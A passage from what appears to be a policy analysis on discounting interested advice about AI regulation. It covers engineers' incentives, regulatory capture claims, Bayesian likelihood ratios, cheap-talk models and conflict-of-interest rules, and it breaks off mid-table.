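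They gave many reasons. Some disliked an ambiguous word or wanted their own main concern included. Some said they could not support a permanent ban, although the text did not mention permanence, or complained that there was no explanation of how the ban would end. Others felt unqualified to recommend policy or did not want the attention. Several thought the safety community had limited political capital and should save it until a catastrophe made people listen.

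The campaigners had an answer to each. They wanted a ban at least as hard to overturn as the existing one on cloning, but they pointed out that no ban is impossible to lift. People who feared standing alone could promise to sign once enough of their peers had. The campaigners also argued against staying silent, because politicians who hear nothing from experts will assume the experts see no need for a ban. One critic replied that the campaigners should have asked researchers what they would sign before writing the statement, as scientific bodies do. The July 2026 statement plainly reflects more effort to find words that many people could accept.

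Most of the researchers the campaigners approached worked outside the frontier companies and had no shares in them or training runs to lose, yet some still kept quiet about a view they held. So when a company engineer declines to sign something similar, her job is only one possible reason. The general public seems less particular about wording. More than 50,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

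### What company staff say about speaking in public

Company staff have some reasons for silence that outsiders lack. Nanda says that an employee at a large company needs permission to talk to journalists or appear on podcasts, and that the communications department often wants the right to edit the recording. If her comments lead to an embarrassing headline, she probably won't be fired, but she may not get permission again. Nanda was more worried that senior managers would come to see safety researchers as troublemakers and stop listening to them. He advises audiences to assume that anyone publicly representing a large company is not fully speaking their mind.

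Given this frank admission, legislators should give less weight to what an employee leaves out. The admission concerns safety researchers, whom the companies hire partly to worry about risks. An engineer on a product team might have even less freedom, or might never have asked for it.

Other insiders describe a vaguer fear. One researcher who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind recalled being afraid to talk publicly, mainly at OpenAI, though in hindsight he could often find nothing concrete to be afraid of. Even when he hardly cared whether he stayed at OpenAI, he was scared of making people angry enough to fire him. A campaigner for a ban says friends at AI companies have told him they would lose face with colleagues if they called for an international agreement to stop the AI race. Those conversations were private, and he retells them as a composite, so they are weak evidence of how common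 the fear is.

The conditions for speaking out seem to vary between companies. A researcher who works on making Anthropic's models more capable wrote publicly that a global moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement on the present course. He said that he regularly told his colleagues so and faced few social consequences, though he did not expect the same elsewhere. At OpenAI, one employee who opposes a pause publicly defended a colleague's right to argue against the AI race.

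The campaigners for a ban thought that people who worry about extinction should praise company researchers who speak out against the race and be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who don't. Some company staff took this as a threat. If such a norm spread, an engineer might support a ban partly to keep her friends in the safety community, and she would be risking less than it seemed. An engineer who spoke against a ban would then be taking a social risk, at least among those friends.

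### Disagreement as an explanation

Nanda replied that the campaigners should consider that he might disagree with them before concluding that he was corrupt. He does not think a ban is politically feasible, and he expects governments would implement one badly. He also doubts that the technical problem is hopeless, and thinks someone who wants to change policy could do more good with other proposals. If he is right about any of this, keeping quiet about a ban is sensible for reasons unrelated to his job.

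His record partly supports him. He signed the right-to-warn letter by name in 2024, when other current employees signed anonymously, and he signed the statement of July 2026. If he were simply afraid to speak, he probably would have signed neither. But his record doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, because the one request he turned down would have ended frontier work.

He also guessed that fewer than 50 company employees, out of thousands, would publicly ask governments to shut down every company including their own. Suppose 50 people at a company of 1,000 did so. The company would have 100 supporters of a shutdown if half of them were willing to say so, and 500 if only one in ten were. An outsider who counted public statements could not tell whether almost everyone there thought a shutdown foolish or half the staff privately wanted one.

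Staying in the job doesn't show what an engineer thinks either. The Anthropic researcher who favours a moratorium still works on making models more capable. He considers it a drawback that his work speeds up AI, but thinks it valuable for Anthropic in particular to have influence. He said he would probably quit if he believed large numbers of people at other companies felt as he did. Believing that few do lets him keep a job he might otherwise have to leave, so he has a reason to believe it. He would also find it very hard to check, because staff at these companies are limited in what they can say in public.

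## Do the supporters of restrictions have interests too?

Opponents of AI regulation often reply that its supporters are self-interested too. They say large companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and safety organisations need AI to look dangerous so that donors keep funding them. If both sides are equally compromised, legislators might hope that the biases cancel out and that they can simply listen to everyone.

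### Rules that large companies can afford

Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. In the classic version, which the economist George Stigler set out in 1971, established firms support strict rules such as licensing to keep out new competitors.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, applied this idea to AI in October 2023. He told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies did not want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, so they were spreading fear of human extinction to get laws that would damage it. That month, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for regulatory capture. He warned that if they succeeded, a few companies would control AI.

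Their argument relies on the fact that an audit takes up a much smaller share of a large company's income than of a small one's. Suppose an audit costs $5 million a year. Anthropic takes in that much in about an hour, while a start-up with $10 million in annual sales would spend half its revenue on it.

Both men had a stake in the outcome. A law against open models would have hurt LeCun's employer, Meta, which was giving away its Llama models, and Ng runs a fund that builds AI start-ups. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) includes LeCun's remarks among the accusations of regulatory capture that seem to serve the accuser. LeCun could still be right, because Meta's strategy doesn't affect what an audit costs.

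David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, has made the accusation most persistently. In October 2025 he said Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring article on the partisan site Freedom Bunker, quotes the remark.

By the following summer, all three men LeCun had named were proposing outside tests for frontier models. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reports that Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, Hassabis an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, and Altman an American-led international forum. Their companies already had the lawyers and security teams to handle certification, which start-ups would find much harder. Sacks called Amodei's version a "DMV for AI", after the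 offices where American drivers queue for licences. *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a DMV* (Kahn, 2026) reports Amodei's reply that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets.

Such an exemption protects start-ups only if the law sets the limit high enough. In October 2026 a bill that Anthropic had drafted was circulating in Congress. It treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model, and Sacks objected that this would eventually catch much smaller companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Today's largest models use about 100 times as much computing, and the laws in California and New York set their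 limits ten times higher than the draft. On ordinary assumptions about chip speeds and rental prices, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs very roughly $15 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. So Sacks's objection to this draft was reasonable. But Anthropic may have chosen the limit out of caution, or copied it from the European Union, which uses the same figure.

### The exchange of December 2026

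On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) called for a federal law on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to develop its successor, and the government could block training or release. Hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities.

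*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) presented these statements as companies begging to be stopped. It also reported Sacks's reply that Amodei's plan was regulatory capture. Sacks wrote, "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," and said the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. VandeHei and Allen added that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones that users can download and strip of their safeguards.

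Sacks's objection applies well to audits and risk assessments, which cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. It doesn't apply well to the waiting period, which would mostly delay whichever company had just trained the most capable model and give its rivals time to catch up.

Some critics have suggested other commercial motives for wanting a slower race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. A social-media user quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion column, claimed that Anthropic had fallen behind schedule and wanted its competitors to wait. Either could be true, but if critics can attribute Amodei's proposal to Anthropic's interests whether the company is ahead or behind, their explanation is very hard to test.

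Parts of the proposal would also hurt Anthropic. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, quotes Amodei as saying that states should mostly stay free to pass stricter laws and that obeying a federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would have asked for the opposite. But Anthropic had recently held a position that suited it better. Mowshowitz wants much stricter regulation than Sacks does, and he too disliked the October draft. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he wrote that it would have overridden so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

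Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) reports that in September Sacks told the companies to slow down if they wanted to and stop asking for anything in return. Anthropic has since slowed down a little. It postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, although UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller experiments continued. Amodei called the delay very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

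He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. The heads of the companies are therefore asking for restrictions that would let frontier work continue, so their appeals are weak evidence of how they would advise on a law that ended it. Investors don't seem to have been alarmed. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10% on the day Amodei published his proposals. But the shares had fallen the week before, and investors may have doubted that Congress would act.

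Sacks has interests too, because venture capitalists make money when start-ups grow quickly and pay little for compliance. Like the company leaders, he recommends a policy that suits him. He prefers to let people sue over harmful products, a policy that would cost start-ups nothing until something went wrong.

### Lobbying for weaker rules

Large companies can also capture regulation by keeping it weak. Wei and colleagues count this as capture if industry influence produces a policy that harms the public. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with policy experts from governments, universities, think tanks and other organisations, none of whom then worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI.

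In 15 of the interviews, experts said the industry steered the agenda, for example by spreading arguments against regulation or by shifting attention from some problems to others. Direct lobbying came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in 9. Most interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none.

Only three of them discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two were doubtful. One said that AI companies were not trying to protect a market because their products had not yet succeeded commercially. The other thought regulatory costs would hardly keep anyone out of an industry where a training run cost a billion dollars.

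Both reasons have weakened since 2024. Anthropic now has a very large market to protect, and a law with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover training runs that cost far less than a billion dollars. Large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that only their competitors have to spend more. A former congressional staffer described this motive, and it still seems plausible. Anthropic says it already follows some of the rules it is proposing.

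The experts weren't neutral either. Ten of the 17 interviews were with people from think tanks, foundations and advocacy groups, who often compete with companies for politicians' attention. Yet most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, a milder verdict than one would expect from people who only wanted to attack the industry.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that legislators who hurry to regulate AI may invite regulatory capture, because even asking useful questions about AI takes technical knowledge. A committee that can't work out where to set a computing limit will ask someone who trains models. That person could suggest a limit so low that it burdens start-ups or so high that it exempts her own employer, and the committee would struggle to spot either mistake.

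### People who are paid to worry

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that two groups supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers sold more when the legal shops were shut. Marc Andreessen, whose venture-capital firm invests in AI companies, applied the comparison to AI in 2023. He likened executives who wanted protection from competitors to the bootleggers, and added that many of the apparent Baptists in AI safety also had a financial motive, because universities, non-profits and companies paid them to predict disaster.

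The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small Californian non-profit that wants an international ban on building superintelligence. One participant in a forum exchange about motives argued that its staff have a stronger financial motive than the founders of companies that make AI more capable. This is somewhat plausible, because MIRI relies on donations, and many donors would stop giving if they decided that AI was safe. A founder can make a fortune while saying that AI is dangerous, as Amodei has.

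The reply was that people with the skills of MIRI's staff could earn far more elsewhere, which is a good answer to the charge about money. An employee's financial interest in her job is the difference between what it pays and what she could earn elsewhere. For a talented programmer at MIRI, that difference is negative, so she would probably become richer if the danger disappeared. The reply is less convincing for a campaigner whose main experience is in warning the public about AI.

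The exchange also confused the question of whether AI is dangerous with the question of whether to ban it. A founder may have no financial reason to deny the danger but an enormous one to oppose a ban. Someone at MIRI has a career interest in the danger being real, regardless of her salary. If she has predicted a catastrophe for 20 years, her reputation, her friendships and her sense of having spent her life well may depend on having been right. That could bias her judgment as easily as a love of training models could bias an engineer's. Selection probably also matters a great deal, because people who accept lower pay to work on a danger usually believed in it beforehand.

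Evaluators and auditors have a more ordinary business interest. Amodei's plan would require every frontier company to accept outside testing, partly by government-licensed organisations, which would gain guaranteed customers. A Hot Air column complains that the evaluators and auditors share funders and social circles with Anthropic and would be independent only on paper, though it offers little evidence that Anthropic would control them. But Wei and colleagues warn that audits can become ineffective when auditors grow close to the companies they inspect, and Mowshowitz, who supports independent audits, asks who would do them.

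A licensing law would probably suit an AI auditor better than either no law or a ban. She needs legislators to consider AI dangerous enough to make audits compulsory, but a ban on frontier AI would leave her with no new frontier models to test, so she doesn't always gain when people become more frightened. She may also need companies to choose her, and they might avoid an auditor with a reputation for failing everyone. A licensing law would probably also suit staff at a government testing institute best, since they could expect a bigger budget and more authority.

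Safety groups may also come to depend financially on the companies they want to restrict. If part of the stock that Anthropic's founders and employees have pledged to charity goes to AI safety, some campaigners' salaries will depend on the company's share price, which would give them a reason to fear the pause they are asking for.

### Academics with companies

Some university researchers own parts of AI companies, though they can look neutral in this argument. In 2024, seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which argued that policymakers should have strong evidence of a risk before committing to far-reaching rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that five of the seventeen had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. One was vice-president of AI research at Meta. The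 others had co-founded companies including World Labs, Databricks and Together.ai, all of which future AI laws might affect.

A disclaimer added to the article in October 2024 stated that several of the researchers had affiliations besides their universities and that the views were their own, but it did not name the companies. Casper and colleagues point out that a policymaker who knew about the ties might have read the article very differently.

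The missing disclosure does not show that these ties shaped the argument. Twelve other researchers put their names to the same text, and Casper and colleagues identified no such ties for them. The article also called for incident reporting and a registry, which an industry trying to avoid all scrutiny would be unlikely to welcome. The five were hardly hiding their companies, which anyone could have found by searching for their names. But busy legislative staff may not search, especially when they see university titles.

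Casper and colleagues think that calls for more evidence can delay regulation, as they did when tobacco and fossil-fuel companies insisted that the science was too uncertain to act on. They also cite Abdalla and Abdalla, who found that a large majority of the computer science professors they studied had at some point worked for or received money from big technology companies. Such ties are too common to distinguish one side of the debate from the other.

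Casper and colleagues have an interest in the outcome too, though probably a smaller one. They want governments to adopt 15 policy goals that would help people identify and study AI's risks, and researchers like them would benefit from the extra information.

### Do the interests cancel out?

Opposing interests cancel out only if they are about equally strong, bear on the same decision, and are shared by similar numbers of advisers. The table compares the main groups using estimates based on people's jobs and holdings, because nobody has measured these interests on a common scale.

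| | What they could gain or lose | How directly a decision affects them | How many share the interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineers at frontier companies** | Shares often worth millions, and work they enjoy | A pause would stop much of their work at once | Thousands |
| **Heads of frontier companies** | Shares worth up to billions, and control of the industry | Directly, under licensing or a pause | A few dozen, with easy access to governments |
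| **Start-up founders and their investors** | Their companies and investments | Depends on the size of model the law covers | Thousands |
| **Evaluators and auditors** | Contracts, salaries and influence | Directly, under a licensing law | Probably hundreds |
| **Campaigners and safety non-profits** | Donations, salaries and reputation | Mostly indirectly | Probably hundreds |

Large companies and auditors could gain from licensing, while start-ups and their investors could lose. A legislator who listened to both sides would probably learn a lot about what the law would cost each kind of company. She might learn less about whether it would protect the public, because neither side's profits depend much on that.

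A pause or a ban would hurt almost everyone with a lot of money at stake, including the large companies, the start-ups that hope to catch up with them, the investors in both, and auditors who need new models to test. Campaigners are the main group with an interest in restrictions, and most have much less at stake. A campaigner who earns $200,000 a year would need 220 years to earn the $44 million in shares that the average Anthropic employee held at the public offering.

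A pause would also affect campaigners less directly than engineers. A campaigner who loses the argument can keep campaigning, and may find it easier to raise money. If she wins a permanent ban, she may eventually need another job. She benefits mainly when people believe AI is dangerous, so bias seems more likely to affect her estimate of the danger than her choice between a pause and a ban. An engineer's bias may instead affect only her view of the remedies. Averaging their views won't correct either error, because the errors concern different questions.

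Even if campaigners are as attached to their cause as engineers are to their work, legislators will probably meet more people with the engineers' interest. Suppose nine advisers each rate a pause ten points too low on a scale of 100, and one rates it ten points too high. Their average is eight points too low. Real advisers are much less uniform. VandeHei and Allen mention a report by their colleague Madison Mills that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models, despite what they would lose. But the imbalance in numbers is probably real, at least among professional lobbyists. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry organisations had hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023.

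## How far should interested advice be discounted?

A legislator who hears from nine engineers and one campaigner has to decide how much each of them should change her mind. She would lose much of what people know about frontier AI if she ignored them all, but trusting them all equally would favor the engineers' view just because there are more of them. She can use probability theory to weigh each opinion, but she needs to know how often advisers answer according to their interests. Nobody has measured that for AI engineers, so any worked example has to use illustrative numbers.

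### One adviser's opinion

Suppose a proposed restriction is either good or bad, and an impartial expert judges correctly 80% of the time in either case. She opposes 80% of bad restrictions and 20% of good ones, so her opposition is four times as likely if the restriction is bad. This factor of four is called the likelihood ratio, and a listener who hears her opposition should multiply their odds that the restriction is bad by it. If the listener starts at even odds, the expert's opposition raises the odds to four to one, or an 80% probability that the restriction is bad. Her support would instead lower that probability to 20%.

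Now suppose that interest alone makes half of all advisers oppose the restriction, and the listener can't tell which half. If the restriction is bad, the interested half and 80% of the impartial half oppose it, so 90% of all advisers do. If it is good, the interested half still oppose it, along with 20% of the impartial half, for a total of 60%. An adviser is therefore 1.5 times as likely to oppose a bad restriction as a good one, and hearing one adviser's opposition moves a listener from even odds to only 60% confidence that the restriction is bad.

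Support for a restriction keeps its full weight, because only impartial advisers give it. A good restriction gets support from 40% of all advisers and a bad one from 10%, so support is still four times as likely when the restriction is good, and the listener moves to 80% in favour.

The discount on opposition depends on how many advisers let their interests decide.

| Share who oppose whatever the evidence | Likelihood ratio of opposition | Listener's confidence that the restriction is bad |
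|---|---|---|
| **None** | 4 | 80% |
| **20%** | 2.33 | 70% |
| **50%** | 1.5 | 60% |
| **Two-thirds** | 1.27 | 56% |
| **90%** | 1.07 | 52% |

The ratio approaches 1 as the share rises but never falls below it. So when an AI company's engineer opposes a pause, that opposition may be almost worthless as evidence against the pause, but it is never evidence for it.

The votes of American drug advisers roughly indicate which row is realistic. Advisers with ties only to a drug's maker support the drug more often than advisers with no ties. If half of those with no ties would vote for it, the difference is as large as if interest alone decided a fifth of the tied advisers' votes. For members of the maker's advisory board, the share would be about two-thirds. These ties may not have caused the votes, and engineers may be more or less biased than doctors, but half is not an absurd guess for the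 share of engineers' advice that interest decides.

Supporters of a restriction may have interests too. Suppose 30% of advisers always oppose it and 20% always support it, leaving half impartial as before. Opposition now comes from 70% of advisers if the restriction is bad and 40% if it is good, a ratio of 1.75. Support comes from 60% if it is good and 30% if it is bad, a ratio of 2. Hearing opposition makes the listener 64% confident that the restriction is bad, and hearing support makes the listener 67% confident that it is good, so support no longer deserves much more weight than opposition. A legislator should therefore ask whether people like the engineer could gain from a law before giving extra credit to the engineer's support for it. Engineers at large companies, for example, might gain from a licensing law.

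### Statements against interest

Courts have used a similar principle for centuries. American federal courts normally exclude hearsay, meaning statements someone made outside the court that a party offers as proof. They make an exception for a statement against interest if the speaker can't testify. Under the rule in the U.S. Code (2013), a reasonable person would have to have made the statement "only if the person believed it to be true", because it went so strongly against the speaker's property or financial interests, or exposed the speaker to legal liability.

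The committee that drafted the rule explained that people don't make damaging statements about themselves unless they have good reason to think them true. It also wanted to cover statements that would expose the speaker to hatred, ridicule or disgrace, because it thought people were as strongly motivated to avoid these as to avoid financial loss. But the rule printed in the Code mentions only property, money, legal claims and liability. It might therefore not cover an engineer who lost her colleagues' respect by calling for a ban, although the committee wanted to include statements like hers.

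The principle gives us much more reason to think the speaker is sincere than to think she is right. In the example above, support for the restriction had a ratio of 4 because the impartial adviser was right 80% of the time. If she were right only 60% of the time, her support would have a ratio of 1.5, however strongly it went against her interests.

The drafting committee also warned that a statement can seem to be against the speaker's interest when it isn't. A suspect in custody who admits guilt and implicates someone else may be trying to please the authorities, though the same words said to an acquaintance would count as against his interest. Similarly, an engineer who criticises her employer may be hoping for a job with a regulator. Under a later wording of the rule in the Federal Rules of Evidence, judges in criminal cases must consider all the circumstances of the statement and any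 evidence that supports or undermines it.

Statements that partly hurt and partly help the speaker need particular care. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a confession's damaging parts don't make its other parts more credible. The court observed that mixing falsehood with truth is one of the most effective ways to lie (quoted by Alexi, a company that sells legal research). Suppose the head of an AI company says that his product could kill everyone and that governments should therefore license a few responsible companies to build it. The warning could drive away customers, while licensing could protect him from competitors. If a listener finds the warning more credible because it could hurt his business, that doesn't make his case for licensing more credible.

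A biased adviser can sometimes be more useful than a neutral one. In *When biased advice is a good thing*, Myers (1998) applied Calvert's model of political advice to foreign policy and argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers in a way that neutral advice cannot. The half of advisers who ignored the evidence can't have this effect, because they never give unexpected advice. An adviser who considers the evidence but demands more of it before supporting a restriction can. Suppose she supports 60% of good restrictions and 10% of bad ones. She is then 6 times as likely to support a good restriction as a bad one, compared with 4 times for an impartial expert, and her support moves a listener from even odds to 86% confidence that the restriction is good. She is only 2.25 times as likely to oppose a bad restriction as a good one, so her opposition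 is weaker evidence.

### A thousand signatures

The ratios for several advisers' opinions can be multiplied together only if the advisers' errors are independent. If ten advisers with independent errors each oppose a restriction, and each opinion has a ratio of 1.5, multiplying the ratios gives odds of about 58 to 1, or 98% confidence, that the restriction is bad.

Suppose instead that all ten work for one company, and there is an even chance that the company's interest decides all their answers. If it does, they will all oppose the restriction whether it is good or bad. If it doesn't, ten impartial experts who are each right 80% of the time will all oppose a bad restriction only 11% of the time, and will almost never all oppose a good one. Unanimous opposition therefore has a probability of about 55% if the restriction is bad and 50% if it is good. The ratio is 1.1, lower than the 1.5 for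 a single engineer, because perfect agreement suggests that something other than the evidence is producing the answers. A single dissenter would make the other nine answers much stronger evidence by showing that the company's interest had not decided them all, though real influences are rarely so all-or-nothing.

People can also make the same mistakes because they have seen the same evidence. *Combining Overlapping Information* examines how a decision maker should combine opinions in this situation. If one engineer has seen the results of ten safety tests, and a colleague has seen five of those and five others, a committee that treats their opinions as independent will in effect count the five shared tests twice.

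*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that a group of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, where *n* people estimate a quantity with equal accuracy and every pair of errors has the same correlation *r*, their average is as precise as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. With a correlation of 0.3, ten people are worth 2.7 independent ones, and a thousand are worth 3.3.

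Readers of an open letter also need to know how many people its organisers asked to sign. If impartial experts sign a call for a pause 80% of the time when it is a good idea and 20% of the time when it is a bad one, organisers could collect 1,000 signatures by asking 1,250 experts about a good pause or 5,000 about a bad one. Readers could not tell which from the list of names. Even the number asked is hard to interpret if some people may not have seen the text before the first count, as with the statement of July 2026.

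### Advisers who choose their words

The interested advisers considered so far answer either yes or no. But an adviser who knows the truth can also slant her answer, and a listener who expects this will adjust for it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information the listener can still get. Their model covers cheap talk, meaning statements that have no direct consequences for the adviser and that the listener cannot check.

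*Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) works through the standard example step by step, and the example fits advice on how strict a law should be. Strictness runs from 0 to 1. The engineer's ideal strictness is *m*, which depends on how dangerous the systems are. She knows *m*, while the listener thinks every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The listener's ideal is stricter by a fixed gap *a*, making it *m* + *a*. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between the law and her own ideal, and both know *a*.

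The engineer can't credibly report an exact value for *m*. If the listener believed her and added 0.1, an engineer who wanted a law of 0.5 would claim to want 0.4. If the listener then learned to add 0.2, the engineer would claim 0.3.

She can still convey something by being vague. Suppose she says either "mild" or "strict" and switches at some point *t*. When the listener hears "mild", she knows that *m* lies between 0 and *t*, so she takes the midpoint and adds the gap, which gives a law of *t*/2 + *a*. When she hears "strict", she chooses (1 + *t*)/2 + *a*. An engineer whose ideal is exactly *t* must like the two laws equally, or she would not switch there. So *t* has to lie halfway between them:

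*t* = ½ [*t*/2 + *a* + (1 + *t*)/2 + *a*], which simplifies to *t* = ½ + 2*a*.

With a gap of 0.1, the engineer switches from "mild" to "strict" at 0.7. "Mild" produces a law of 0.45 and "strict" a law of 0.95. Both are 0.25 away from 0.7, so at that point she has no reason to prefer either word. Below it she prefers the law that "mild" produces, and above it she prefers the law that "strict" produces.

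A third message would not be credible. Dean shows that *p* different messages are possible only if 1/*p* is greater than 2*a*(*p* − 1), where *a* is the gap. Three messages therefore need a gap below about 0.083, and two need a gap below 0.25. At 0.25 the switching point reaches 1, so the engineer would say "mild" however dangerous the systems were, and the listener would learn nothing.

Advice limited to two messages is still very useful. Without advice, the listener's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) would be 0.29 on this scale, and with a gap of 0.1 the engineer's advice reduces it to 0.18. The engineer's warning is more precise than the reassurance, because "strict" places *m* in the top 30% of the range, while "mild" leaves the other 70% open. The reverse holds for a campaigner who wants the law to be stricter than the listener does by 0.1. The campaigner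 switches from "mild" to "strict" at 0.3, so "mild" places *m* in the bottom 30%.

Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected errors in Crawford and Sobel's proof, but the theorem still holds. Its practical use is more limited, because nobody can measure the gap between what an engineer wants and what the public wants on a scale from 0 to 1, and a listener who misjudges the gap will misread the advice. Even when the gap is small, both sides may settle into what game theorists call babbling, in which the adviser says anything and the listener ignores it. But the result gives legislators a good reason to choose their questions carefully. An engineer and a legislator may want very different things on a ban but almost the same thing on how to report a security flaw, so the engineer can be far more informative about the flaw.

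### Consulting a second adviser

In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) modelled a decision maker who consults two biased experts in turn. They found that consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. With opposing biases, the decision maker may even learn the whole truth if the experts can reply to each other in an extended debate.

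This supports inviting an engineer who opposes a pause and a specialist who favours one, and letting them answer each other instead of giving separate statements. The exchange works well only if both understand the subject. A campaigner who has never seen a company's test results can't point out that the engineer has misdescribed them. Two engineers from the same company could also be more useful than the model implies, because in practice each knows things that the other doesn't.

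A legislator may also have to choose between an expert who shares her aims and one who knows more. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) find in *The Choice of Political Advisors* that as the better-informed adviser's bias grows, a leader who consults both may do better to drop the aligned one, because this keeps the better-informed one truthful. One possible reason is that a lie from a sole adviser moves the decision further than that adviser wants, while a lie from one of two advisers moves it less and is therefore more tempting. If the bias grows further still, the leader eventually replaces the better-informed adviser. A committee with a trustworthy but less-informed adviser on its staff might therefore get more honest answers from an engineer by relying on the engineer alone, though this would be risky if the committee had misjudged the engineer's bias.

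### Advisers who believe what they say

In these models the adviser knows the truth and decides how much of it to reveal. An engineer misled by motivated reasoning says what she believes, which can make her bias easier to correct for. If she always sincerely recommended a law 0.1 milder than the evidence justified, a listener could add 0.1 to each recommendation to get the right one. She wouldn't respond to this correction by making her recommendations even milder, as a strategic adviser would.

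Nobody knows how large her error is. If it could be anything from 0 to 0.4, a listener who adds 0.2 may still be wrong by as much as 0.2 in either direction. The error is also probably smaller for test results than for forecasts. And if she never looked for evidence against her view, correcting her answer won't reveal what she would have found.

In a debate, a strategic adviser may give up a false claim when an opponent threatens to expose it, but one who sincerely believes the claim may just think the opponent is biased. The debate can still help the listener, who hears evidence from the opponent that the adviser left out.

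Real advisers are probably both sincere and strategic. An engineer may sincerely believe that a pause would fail, and also leave out an embarrassing test result because she thinks legislators would overreact to it. Legislators who can't tell how much of the advice is sincere and how much is strategic should prefer questions whose answers somebody can check.

### Evidence that needs no discount

Suppose an engineer tells a committee that a bill's 30-day deadline for safety testing is impossible because one of the required tests takes 60 days. If she only asserts this, the committee should discount it, since she would benefit if the bill failed. If she hands over the test procedure and an independent laboratory also needs 60 days, her motive no longer matters. Her motive also doesn't matter if she makes an argument whose steps the committee can follow, such as showing that two clauses of the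 bill contradict each other.

Checking can establish whether the stated facts are correct, but not whether the engineer left out other relevant ones. The 60-day test may have a 10-day version that the engineer didn't mention. Committees can reduce this problem by asking for complete sets of results instead of examples. If a company could easily publish its scores on ten standard tests and publishes only seven, a reasonable listener will suspect that the other three were worse. A company may have an innocent reason for withholding a result, such as not wanting to describe a method for making weapons, but it could still show the result to an evaluator with a security clearance.

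The discount still applies in full to claims that nobody outside the company can check. Honest engineers therefore have a reason to want their employers to release more data, because outsiders would then discount their advice less.

### What a system can do and how much risk to accept

An engineer's opinion of a pause combines a technical judgment with a judgment about values. Suppose two engineers agree that a one-year pause would lower the chance of a catastrophe from 3% to 2% and delay some new medicines by a year. The pause prevents a catastrophe in one case out of 100 and delays the medicines in every case, so it is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would be more than 100 times as bad as the delay. If only one of the engineers thinks it would be, that engineer will support the pause and the other will oppose it.

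Engineers know much more than most people about what a system can do, how it fails and which safeguards have worked. Their training gives them no special authority on whether a catastrophe is 100 times as bad as a year without new medicines, or on who should bear the risk, so their views on these moral questions count the same as anyone else's.

Some factual questions also lie outside engineering. Whether inspectors could detect a secret training run depends partly on chips and electricity, which an engineer may understand very well. But a diplomat could probably judge better whether a government would let the inspectors in.

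The likelihood ratios at the start rest on the assumption that a restriction is simply good or bad. If people want different things, an impartial and perfectly informed engineer can give an answer that is right by her own values but wrong by the public's. A legislator can avoid some of this confusion by asking engineers for estimates instead of verdicts. She might ask how likely a model is to help someone attack a power grid, and how much that chance would fall if its release were delayed by six months.

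Anyone weighing an engineer's advice should also look for value judgments in phrases that sound technical. An engineer who says that a model is "safe enough to release" may have measured that it gives dangerous instructions once in 10,000 attempts. She can properly report that measurement, and another laboratory can repeat it. But whether one in 10,000 is safe enough depends on how much harm the instructions could do and how much of it people are willing to accept, and neither she nor her employer is entitled to decide that for them.

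## Which rules limit the influence of interests on AI advice?

Governments usually have rules about who may advise them and what advisers must first disclose or give up, and rarely calculate how much to discount an adviser's views. Most of these rules come from disputes about money, so they may do little about an adviser's wish to keep building frontier systems.

A useful test case is an engineer who has left a frontier company, sold all her shares and joined a government advisory panel on AI. She misses the work and hopes to return to it in a year or two. If the panel recommends a pause and the government agrees, that work may no longer exist.

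### What each rule can reach

| | What it requires | Effect on shares and pay | Effect on the wish to return |
|---|---|---|---|
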